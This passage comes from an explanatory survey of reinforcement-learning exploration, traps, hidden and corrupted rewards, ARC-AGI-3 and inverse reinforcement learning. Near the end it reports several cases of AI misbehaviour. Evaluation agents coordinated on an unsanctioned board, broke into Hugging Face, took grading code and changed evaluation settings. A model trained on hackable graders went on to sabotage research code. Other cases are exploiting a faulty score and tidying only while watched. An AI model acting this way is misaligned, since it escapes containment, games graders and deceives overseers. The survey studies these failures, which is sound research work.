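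The robot's exploration now depends on how unsure it is. Say it starts with tallies of one "opened" and one "stuck" for the bottom drawer, then adds the stuck pull. It has plenty of data on the top drawer, so in nearly every world it draws, that drawer opens about 60% of the time. The chance that it draws a world where the bottom drawer opens more often than the top one is 0.4² = 0.16, so it tries the bottom drawer about one evening in six. After another stuck pull, the chance falls to 0.4³, or about 0.06.

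Osband and colleagues proved that the method's expected regret is of the order of τS√(AT), where τ is the length of an episode. Their proof uses the fact that, given everything the agent has seen, the true world and the sampled world have the same probability distribution. On average, therefore, the best policy for the sampled world would earn as much reward there as the true best policy would earn in the true world. This means the agent's expected regret equals the expected gap between the reward its policy would earn in the sampled world and the reward it actually collects. A large gap means the sampled world was wrong about something the agent has just observed, and the update corrects it.

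In their simulations, posterior sampling clearly beat UCRL2. But posterior sampling's guarantee is weaker in one way, because it holds only on average over worlds drawn from the agent's prior, while the UCRL2 bound holds in every world that meets the assumptions.

### Doors that lock behind you

The regret bound for UCRL2 requires a finite diameter D, and the bound for posterior sampling requires regular resets. Both conditions mean that the agent can always recover. If a drawer gets stuck, the robot loses one evening and can then choose again. If some mistake is permanent, D is infinite, and so is the UCRL2 bound.

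Imagine that the robot delivers mail and is standing in a corridor with two identical doors. Behind one is the mailroom, where it will earn 1 point per step. Behind the other is a stairwell whose door locks behind it, where it will earn nothing forever. It can also stay in the corridor and earn 0.6 per step by handing letters to people who walk past. Nothing in the corridor indicates which door is which. This is its regret over T steps:

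| What the robot does | Mailroom on the left | Mailroom on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the left door | 0 | T |
| Takes the right door | T | 0 |
| Flips a coin | T/2 on average | T/2 on average |
| Stays in the corridor | 0.4T | 0.4T |

In every row the two regrets add up to at least 0.8T. Waiting doesn't help, because the robot learns nothing in the corridor. Choosing among the options at random doesn't help either. So whatever the robot does, its expected regret is at least 0.4T in one of the two worlds, and its average loss per step never shrinks. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call a version of this problem without the corridor "Heaven or Hell".

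An optimistic robot rates both doors at 1, above the corridor's 0.6, so it immediately walks through one of them. This fails to solve the puzzle and is also worse than taking the corridor, because a door is worth only 0.5 on average.

The people who design these algorithms know about this problem. Brafman and Tennenholtz observed that a learner without prior knowledge can't be expected to guess the one action that avoids a bad state, and they thought their results were most interesting for worlds where every state can be reached from every other. This reachability assumption is still standard in recent theory, such as *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025). Some researchers avoid the problem by redefining regret to compare the learner with the best it could do from wherever it has ended up. Plaut and colleagues object that this counts a robot in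 the stairwell as a success, because it can do nothing better from there.

States the agent may be unable to reach cause a milder problem. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) considers an action that leads to a better state with a small probability ε, which may be zero. In easier environments, regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T. Here, no efficient learner can achieve that rate without prior knowledge, because it has to keep trying an action that may never lead to the better state.

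### Protecting a learner from traps

The easiest protection is to restrict exploration. A designer can list the forbidden actions, or give the robot a policy that is known to be safe and let it make only small changes. This works if somebody already knows where the traps are, but the robot misses any reward it could get only by going outside those limits. For example, a robot that may not open doors permanently loses 0.4 points per step.

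*Learning to Undo* (2025) has the agent score how reversible each action is, from 0 to 1, and subtract a penalty of λ(1 − score) from the reward. With λ = 2, an action that scores 0.9 loses 0.2 points and one that scores 0 loses 2. The agent also rolls back moves that turn out badly. This should help with mistakes that are hard to reverse, but it is less useful for the stairwell. A robot that learns the scores only from its own experience can't use them to judge the first door it tries, and rolling back a move requires returning the world to an earlier state, which is possible in a simulator but not in a building.

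The robot could also ask a mentor how to act in an unfamiliar world, rather than what its user wants. In Plaut and colleagues' method, the mentor shows the agent what they would do in the current situation. The agent remembers each situation in which it asked and what the mentor did. When it faces a new situation, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. If the mentor chose that action in a sufficiently similar situation, the agent takes it; otherwise, it asks. It also asks at random now and then so that the ordinary algorithm keeps learning.

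The standard for "sufficiently similar" has to get stricter the longer the agent will run. An error rate of one in a thousand is fine if each error wastes one step, but if each error is fatal, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore needed the total risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's own, not just the average, to go to zero as the planned running time grows.

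Plaut and colleagues proved that the agent's regret and its number of questions both grow more slowly than T, the number of steps, so over time it does nearly as well as the mentor and rarely asks for help. To their knowledge, this is the first such guarantee for worlds with traps and infinitely many states. Both quantities grow roughly as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps require about 32,000 questions if n is 1, but more than 500,000 if n is 10, which means asking on more than half the steps. The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, which nobody knows how to do in general. The guarantee only compares the agent with the mentor. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent in a finite world can do better than the mentor and approach the best possible reward,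 provided the mentor never does anything unsafe and sometimes picks the best action.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a pessimistic agent that can ask a mentor for help. The agent considers the most probable worlds, taking just enough of them to cover more than a fraction β of its belief, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across them. Suppose the mail robot is 97% sure that the mailroom is on the left, and that staying in the corridor is no longer an option. With β = 0.95, it considers only that world and takes the left door. With β = 0.99, it has to consider both worlds, so the worst case for either door is zero and it asks the mentor. It may also ask whenever the mentor seems likely to do much better than its own cautious plan.

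Cohen and Hutter proved that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of asking goes to zero. They also proved that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the one to cause an event that hasn't happened before, even if nobody thought to describe that event to it. This is because for any such event, say a flood in the server room, there is a possible world exactly like the real one except that all reward stops once the event occurs. No observation can count against that world until there is a flood, so it stays on the agent's list, and the worst case for flooding the server room is always zero reward.

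This guarantee covers even dangers that the designers overlooked. But the agent treats good novelties the same way as bad ones, so a robot that has never opened a window will probably leave that to the mentor. The guarantees about performance hold only in the limit, and Cohen and Hutter concede that the agent is intractable except with very simple sets of possible worlds. They also cite experiments from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

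### AIXI and priors that prevent exploration

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is the standard theoretical model of a perfect Bayesian reasoner. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives each a positive prior probability, which is higher for simpler environments. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and picks the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers have used it as an ideal for judging real agents.

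"Simpler" means having a shorter program, and a program's length depends on the programming language. For pure prediction, the choice of language hardly matters because it changes the total number of errors by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that for an agent that acts, the choice can permanently affect how it behaves.

For any policy that a computer could follow, such as "stay in the corridor", there is a *dogmatic prior* that gives most of its weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. If this world gets ten times the weight of everything else combined, its probability is about 0.91. Even if leaving the corridor would give the maximum reward of 1 per step, the agent values leaving at no more than about 0.09, so it stays as long as it expects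 more than 0.1 from staying.

More time doesn't help, because while the agent stays in the corridor, the punishing world and the normal ones predict the same observations, so its belief never changes. Unlike a predictor, which finds out the right answer whatever it guessed, an agent sees only the results of its own actions. In his 2016 thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike noted that such a prior can keep AIXI playing any slot machine that pays anything at all. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory, whose behavior depends on a choice of prior that nobody knows how to make objectively.

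The dogmatic prior is contrived, and a designer is unlikely to pick one by accident. But its hypothesis of a punishing world is the same kind that keeps Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent from flooding the server room. An agent can't refute either hypothesis without taking the risk. The pessimistic agent avoids paralysis because its mentor can open the door and show that nothing terrible happens.

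*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that the usual remedy for a dogmatic prior in AIXI is to add exploration, for instance by Thompson sampling. Exploration stops the agent from avoiding traps that don't exist, but an agent that explores enough to overcome a dogmatic prior will also fall into any real ones.

### Mapping a world before the goal is known

So far the robot has known what earns points while it explores, but sometimes the goal comes later or keeps changing. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits the work into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent explores for a number of episodes without seeing any rewards. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function, possibly one chosen to make the task hard, and has to produce a good policy from the data it collected, without interacting with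 the environment again.

Before it is given a reward function, the agent sets itself practice goals. For each state and each step of the episode, it defines a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 for everything else, then runs an ordinary learning algorithm on that reward. This produces a set of policies that reach each state about as often as any policy could. The agent repeatedly runs policies chosen at random from this set and estimates the transition probabilities from what it observes. When it is given a real reward function, it plans with those estimates. The agent can ignore states that are almost impossible to reach, because a state that no policy can visit more than once in a million episodes hardly affects the value of any policy.

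With S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and a permitted error of ε, the exploration phase takes on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, leaving out logarithms and smaller terms. The resulting map works for any number of reward functions. Jin and colleagues also proved that any method needs at least about H²S²A/ε² episodes. An agent that knows its reward function in advance needs only about H²SA/ε², so not knowing the goal multiplies the episodes needed by roughly the number of states. An agent with a known reward needs to learn only how good each action's results are on average, while an agent without one must learn how likely each result is, since any of them might matter.

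*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) replaced the earlier method's separate practice goals with a variant of UCRL that reduces the error for all policies and rewards at once, and needed fewer episodes. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extended the approach to environments with too many states to list, where a smaller set of features describes each state. In such environments, learning without knowing the goal may take no more episodes than learning with a known goal, according to *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022).

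All of this relies on the world resetting after each episode. On a real desk, the robot can easily knock a mug to the floor and break it, so Jin and colleagues' method would have it practice reaching that state as reliably as possible. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) reports that adding a safety requirement requires very little extra exploration. But somebody has to state the requirement before the robot starts, which means telling it part of the objective.

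## Finding the goal by acting when nobody has stated it

A reward-free explorer can learn how its environment works before it knows the goal, but it needs somebody to supply a reward function afterward. If nobody does, the agent can still try things and watch for signs of success, as people do with a video game that has no manual.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a collection of such games, is the cleanest test so far of whether an agent can find a goal by itself. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how efficiently AI systems pick up new skills, released it in March 2026 and describes its design in the technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells, and nothing moves until the player acts. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that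 random play sometimes solves it, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players couldn't guess the rules from other games. The prompt tells an AI model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what winning involves.

The score depends on how many actions the agent takes, not on how much it thinks. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions among people who completed it on their first encounter with the game, divides that by the agent's number and squares the result. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human median gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An agent that tries every button in every position will therefore score close to zero even if it eventually wins.

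ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans score 100%. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept the game only if at least two people finished every level. So some people can solve each game, but a typical person doesn't solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

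AI models' scores rose from almost nothing to the maximum in about eight months. The table gives scores on games that ARC Prize keeps private, under two kinds of test software. Between turns, the standard software keeps only the notes a model writes, while the newer "provider adapter" also keeps the model's private reasoning.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard software | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
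| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The launch announcement gave 0.26% for "frontier AI", but the technical paper lists Opus 4.6 as the best model at release, with 0.5%. The 100% for GPT-6.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which gives one score per model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the standard-software scores for the two November models, taken from results that ARC Prize released on December 4. That release also covered a competition for programs that run offline on limited hardware, which the team Tufa Labs won with 72.56%.

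### How the models worked out the rules

The best entries in a 2025 preview competition relied mostly on search. The winner trained a small network to predict which actions would change the picture, tried those, and scored 12.58%. GPT-6 Astra needed far less trial and error. With the provider adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

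In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves it still had to make. In one game it wrote "rotate=(49,18)" to record that clicking that cell turned a mechanism, then planned a sequence of extensions and retractions in the same notation. Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July, translating games into algebra and writing equations for reflections, according to *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* in The Decoder.

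When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote a small program for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. A fourth program compared predictions with what happened on the screen.

Other systems use the same loop of guessing a rule, predicting with it and checking the result. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that tests its guesses with short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed and rejected rules. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues), a model writes each game's mechanism as a program and revises it whenever a prediction fails. The system also treats what counts as success as a hypothesis to revise.

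R-max, by contrast, learns about each state separately. The number of possible pictures on a grid of 4,096 cells in 16 colors is over 4,900 digits long, and no agent could visit even a tiny fraction of them. But the rule "clicking here turns the mechanism" covers an enormous number of pictures, and one or two clicks may be enough to confirm it. Astra's advantage is, in effect, a good prior, which gives weight to the sort of rule that a game designer would write. In a world whose rules had no such pattern, Astra would have to count visits to each state, as R-max does.

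### Why the test software mattered

Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when ARC Prize changed the software that connects the model to the game. OpenAI had found the reason in July, when it investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. The standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves.

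In effect, the software deleted most of the agent's belief after each action. Exploration is worthwhile only if the agent can use what it learns, so an agent that forgot the result of its first pull would gain nothing from trying the mystery slot machine.

OpenAI turned on two settings that its own products use, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Astra's results are more extreme. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the adapter, well above its best score with the standard software. (With the standard software it did better at "none", 35.2%, than at "low", 17.5%. Perhaps a model that can't reason in private puts more of its thinking into the notes, which survive.)

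Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different software. With the standard software, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

On whether to count the adapter, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, thinks general-purpose settings are acceptable if they are open to every customer and weren't built for these games, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. This seems right, since an agent's memory is part of the agent. The standard software is still useful for comparing models on equal terms, but the scores partly depend on how well the models take notes.

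### A goal that confirms itself

Nobody states the goal of these games, but the level number shows when a model has reached it. OpenAI notes that a model can't see its score but can see which level it is on. When the level goes up, the model can guess the goal from what it just did and test that guess on the next level. The goal is therefore one more rule of the game, "this arrangement leads to the next level", and an agent can learn it the same way it learns what the buttons do.

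ARC-AGI-3 is therefore closer to the problem of an unknown environment than to the problem of the papers on the desk. Mistakes in the games are also easy to recover from, because a wrong guess usually wastes a few actions and many moves can be undone. ARC Prize cautions that the games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, was impressed that Astra builds symbolic models of its surroundings. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expected it to work best where a machine can check Astra's answers.

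The results show that the lack of a stated goal is no longer much of an obstacle for the best models when the environment reliably confirms success. The task remains difficult when that confirmation is missing, hard to obtain, wrong or ambiguous.

### Rewards that are hidden or cost something to see

Suppose the desk's owner is willing to rate the robot's work but finds it annoying to be asked. The reward is how pleased or displeased the owner is with the work. It is the same whether or not the robot asks, but the robot sees it only by asking. Krueger, Leike and colleagues (2020) call this problem *Active Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, the agent chooses an action and whether to see the reward, with a fixed penalty for seeing it.

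The two slot machines from earlier show what a look is worth. Now the agent learns whether a pull paid only if it pays a fee. Say it has T pulls, starts with the mystery machine and looks once. With probability 0.5 it sees a win and stays, expecting 2/3 per pull from then on. Otherwise it switches and expects 1/2. Compared with never looking, it gains

(T − 1) × 0.5 × (2/3 − 1/2) = (T − 1)/12.

With two pulls, that is 0.083, so a fee of 0.1 isn't worth paying. With three pulls it is 0.167, and the agent should look. With 100 pulls it is 8.25, and further looks may be worth paying for too. The value of seeing a reward depends on how many later choices it can improve, which makes it hard to calculate. Krueger and colleagues found that computing it exactly is intractable even for slot machines, so they tested rules of thumb. One rule estimates how many looks it would take to change which machine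 the agent believes is better, and the agent stops looking when those looks would cost more than the change could gain.

The standard methods of exploration, optimism and posterior sampling, fail here because both plan as if one particular world were the true one. Such a plan treats the rewards as already known, so observing them has no value. Neither method would ever give up reward to observe them, however unsure the agent was.

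*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) considers a more general case. It separates the environment, which produces the rewards, from a *monitor*, which determines whether the agent sees them. The monitor might be a camera, a battery-powered sensor or a supervisor who is present only part of the day. It can have its own states and penalties, and the agent may be able to influence it, for instance by switching the camera on. When the monitor isn't working, the agent receives a blank in place of the reward. The agent still aims to maximize all the reward, including the part it doesn't see.

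If the robot counts missing rewards as zero, it will learn the wrong behavior. If it loses fifty points for breaking a mug on camera, for example, it will learn that breaking mugs off camera is better. If it usually earns points for tidying, it will learn to tidy only while somebody is watching. A better agent uses the rewards it sees to learn what each action is worth, then applies those estimates when the monitor is off.

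That works if the agent can see the reward for every action at least occasionally, but some rewards may never be visible. If the owner never mentions the papers, the agent can't learn from practice whether binning them is good or bad. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) have the agent assume the worst about rewards it can never observe. As with Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, this protects against disasters but also makes the agent avoid many harmless actions.

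### A visible score that is wrong

Unlike a missing score, a false score gives the agent no sign that something is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, because that earned more points than finishing the race. A broken sensor or a bug can also produce a false score. In each case, the observed reward differs from the true reward in some states.

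Everitt and colleagues proved that if the agent knows nothing about where the errors are, it can't learn to do well. Suppose the robot can spend each of its T evenings on either of two jobs, and the display shows 1 point for the first job and 0 for the second. In one possible world the display is right, and in another both readings are reversed. The robot sees the same numbers in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends G evenings on the first job, it truly earns G points in one world and T − G in the other. The best policy earns T in either world, so the robot's two regrets, T − G and G, add up to T. In at least one of the worlds, the robot loses at least half of what it could have earned.

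When any true reward and any pattern of errors are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy, and more experience doesn't lower this bound. Unlike the mail robot, which couldn't learn which door led to the stairwell without risking disaster, this robot can try both jobs as often as it likes, but it never finds out which one is worth doing.

In practice, people know something about the errors. For example, they may know that only a few states are faulty. An ordinary reward maximizer can still do very badly, because it goes wherever the reading is highest, and that reading may come from a faulty sensor. Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing less greedily. Imagine 100 places where the robot could work, with true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. One of them is worthless, but its sensor reads 1. The maximizer goes there and earns nothing. A robot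 that picks at random among all the places with readings of at least 0.9 has about ten good options and one bad one, so it earns about 0.8 or more per step on average. It may miss the best place, but it avoids relying on any single reading.

This depends on there being many good places and few faulty ones. Random choice helps much less if faults are common or if a capable agent can create them.

The other remedy is to get evidence about a state from outside that state. If a sensor on the desk is the robot's only source of information about the desk, the robot can't check it. With several independent sources, most of them sound, it can take a majority vote. If at most q sources are faulty, 2q + 1 are enough, so three sources can handle one fault. For a household robot, the obvious additional sources are people.

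### Rewards that fit several goals

A reward can be correct and always visible yet fit more than one goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a platform game called CoinRun. The agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was at the far right of every training level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skillfully but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level.

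"Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level, so no number of extra levels of the same kind would have helped the agent tell them apart. It pursued whichever goal the network happened to learn more easily. But putting the coin in a random place in as few as 2% of training levels made the agent much better at going for it.

A Bayesian agent would finish the original training still considering both goals possible. If it then saw a coin halfway through a level, it could recognize that the two goals now called for different actions. The trained network had only a policy, and it ran to the right with no sign of uncertainty. This is arguably worse than being uncertain about the goal, because an agent that doesn't detect the ambiguity has no reason to look for more evidence.

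Language models can make the same mistake. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues gave a model called Gopher examples of a helper that asked for the value of each unknown letter before working out a sum. When a sum had no unknown letters, Gopher often asked something anyway, such as what 6 was. The examples fit "ask for what you need" and "ask before you answer" equally well. An agent may therefore ask questions without being unsure of anything.

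Later work has tried to choose training levels better. If the two goals disagree in only one level out of ten thousand, an agent trained on a random mix can get that level wrong every time and hardly lower its average. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied training that concentrates on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. They proved that an agent close to optimal by this standard can't pursue the wrong goal, while one close to optimal on average can. In their experiments with small mazes, these methods were more robust than random training, though they didn't always find the right policy. The methods also need a generator that can produce the revealing levels and a reward that is correct in them. In the desk example, somebody would have to think of including tax records among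 the papers.

### The scoring rule and its purpose

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

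OpenAI's account of a related episode gives some support to this reading. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), on July 19 five agents, building on the work of others, ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers and retrieved private grading code. An agent that wanted to know how its work would be marked would look for grading code. But the five also changed evaluation settings, which goes beyond finding out how they would be marked. METR's word "seemed" also matters, because an agent's behavior and written reasoning are evidence about its motive but don't settle it.

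If METR is right, these agents, like a player of ARC-AGI-3, faced a test without being told what counted as success, and they tried to find out by acting. They looked for the *scoring rule*, the procedure that turns their behavior into a number. They could have found the whole rule without learning the *purpose* of the evaluation, which is whatever the people running it wanted to achieve. Presumably OpenAI wanted to know what its agents could do inside a contained test, and breaking out of the test defeats that purpose under any scoring rule.

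In ARC-AGI-3, the scoring rule also differs from what ARC Prize was trying to measure, which is how quickly machines learn. The rule counts actions and ignores thinking time. An agent that discovered this would know to think longer and take fewer actions, but it wouldn't know what the score was meant to measure. Astra scored 99.9% without knowing the rule, because doing the task well in these games is almost the same as scoring well.

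As long as a task's purpose and the grader's score call for the same actions, nobody can tell from an agent's behavior which one it is pursuing. They call for different actions when the agent finds a fault in the grader, because an agent pursuing the purpose has a reason to report the fault and one pursuing the score has a reason to exploit it. Training tends to favor pursuing the score, because the rewards come from the grader.

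People can still influence what an agent learns from a faulty grader by what they tell the agent about it. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on programming tasks where it could get full marks by cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in unrelated tests, including sabotaging research code. When the researchers kept the same grader and rewards but said in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model cheated just as much, but its bad behavior elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

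An agent that is unsure of its objective can reasonably want to know how it will be scored, as a new employee might, because the scoring rule is good evidence of what its designer had in mind. But it makes a mistake if it takes the rule to be the objective. Suppose the desk robot discovers that its score is the percentage of bare desk in the evening photograph. It can infer that the owner likes a clear surface, but it still doesn't know what the owner wants done with the papers. If it treats the score as the goal, it sees no need to find out and throws the papers away to clear the desk.

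## Inferring the objective from what people do and say

The owner of the desk comes back, takes one sheet off the pile, files it in a cabinet and leaves without a word. This is evidence about what the owner wants done with the rest of the papers, because someone who wanted them all in the bin probably wouldn't have filed one. To use this evidence, the robot needs a rule that connects what people do with what they want.

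### From behavior to a reward function

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with somebody's behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the person being watched, the expert, behaves optimally. If so, in every state the expert's action must be at least as good as taking any other action once and then going back to the expert's policy. As a condition on the list of rewards r, this becomes

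(T_π − T_a)(I − γT_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a.

T_π contains the transition probabilities under the expert's policy, and T_a contains those for action a. The product (I − γT_π)⁻¹ r is the value of each state under the expert's policy, so the condition compares the values of the states that the expert's action and action a lead to. Every inequality is linear in r, so a computer can solve the problem easily. But many reward functions satisfy all the inequalities, including one that is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell therefore chose a reward function that makes the expert's policy better than the alternatives by the largest possible margin.

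The robot could instead copy the owner's movements. Ramachandran and Amir argue that the reward function is more useful because it still applies when the environment changes. If the cabinet is full tomorrow, copying the owner's movements won't store the papers, but a robot that knows the owner wants them kept can find another place for them. The robot may not need the exact reward function, though. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's reward function, without recovering that function.

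Ramachandran and Amir assigned a probability to each candidate reward function instead of choosing one. Their method works with a handful of observed actions and allows the expert to make mistakes, though it assumes that the expert is trying to collect reward rather than exploring. They proved that when the expert is optimal and the learner sees the whole policy, Ng and Russell's answer is the most probable reward function under a prior in which most rewards are close to zero. Reporting only the most probable function can mislead if several very different ones are nearly as probable.

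The full calculation is hard because the learner has to work out the best policy for every candidate reward function. Ramachandran and Amir's program instead takes small random steps from one candidate to the next and spends more time on the probable ones. A small step rarely changes the best policy, so the program can usually reuse the last one. In simulated worlds with 10 to 1,000 states, its estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's method.

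### People who usually choose well

Bayes' rule needs the probability of each action given each objective. The usual choice is the *noisily rational* model, which economists and psychologists also use:

P(action | θ) = exp(β × value of the action under θ) / (the same quantity, summed over all available actions)

The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is zero, the person chooses at random. As β grows, the person makes fewer mistakes, especially serious ones, and in the limit always picks the best option.

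Before the owner came back, the robot gave *bin* a probability of 0.6. Say that filing a sheet is worth +1 if papers are to be kept and −1 if they are to be binned, and that binning the sheet has the opposite values. With β = 1, an owner who wants papers kept files the sheet with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁻¹) = 0.88, and one who wants them binned does so with probability 0.12. The new probability of *bin* is

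(0.6 × 0.12) / (0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.88) = 0.17.

The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Chance of filing if *keep* | Chance of filing if *bin* | Probability of *bin* afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

Each filed sheet multiplies the odds of *bin* against *keep* by e^(−2β), so five sheets at β = 0.2 are as much evidence as one at β = 1. With the earlier payoffs, binning the whole pile beats stacking it only if *bin* has a probability above 0.55. After one filed sheet, the robot therefore stacks the papers if β is above about 0.1. At β = 1 stacking wins by a wide margin, because binning is worth about −6.6 on average. At β = 0.2 binning is worth about zero, and stacking is worth only one point more.

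Occasional mistakes help the robot infer how much better one option is than another, because people make serious mistakes less often. But β and value appear in the formula only as a product, so the robot cannot distinguish a careless owner with strong preferences from a careful owner with weak ones.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Researchers often set β to 1 without measuring it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If people make no mistakes, the true reward function fits their choices as well as any other, whatever β the learner assumes, so a low estimate only makes the learner less confident. But if a person makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under the true reward function falls exponentially as β rises. If an owner who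 wants the papers gone files one sheet by accident, a robot that assumes β = 3 will be more than 99% sure of the wrong objective.

Ghosal and colleagues suggest measuring β by giving people a known goal and seeing how well they pursue it. They had seven people steer through a small grid world with slippery controls and also choose between pairs of routes. A β fitted to each person's performance on other tasks gave better estimates of the reward from steering than β = 1. The fitted β was no worse for the route choices, which people nearly always got right. The study is tiny, and outside a laboratory it is hard to give people a goal and be sure they have adopted it.

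Even with a well-chosen β, the model treats errors as random, and many human errors aren't. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman showed people an agent that went to a donut store more often than anywhere else. The participants also considered how the agent planned, so they didn't simply conclude that it valued donuts most. An algorithm that equates the most frequent choice with the most valued one would make that mistake.

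Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, in small random worlds with 64 possible reward functions. When the learner treated a biased person's errors as random noise, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the person and kept its prior. When it knew the bias, it often learned more than it could have from a perfectly rational person. In their driving example, a far-sighted driver does the same thing whether or not they like speed, because pulling out to pass isn't worth it in the end. A short-sighted driver who likes speed pulls out anyway, which reveals the preference. Knowing a person's exact bias is difficult, but in the simulations, assuming the right type of bias without its exact strength still worked better than assuming random noise.

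### Comparisons, corrections, instructions and tidy rooms

People reveal what they want in many other ways, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula covers most of them. It treats whatever the person did as a choice from a set of options, each of which stands for some robot behavior. It assumes the person is more likely to pick an option if its behavior has a higher reward. To use a new kind of evidence, a designer has to specify the options and what each one stands for.

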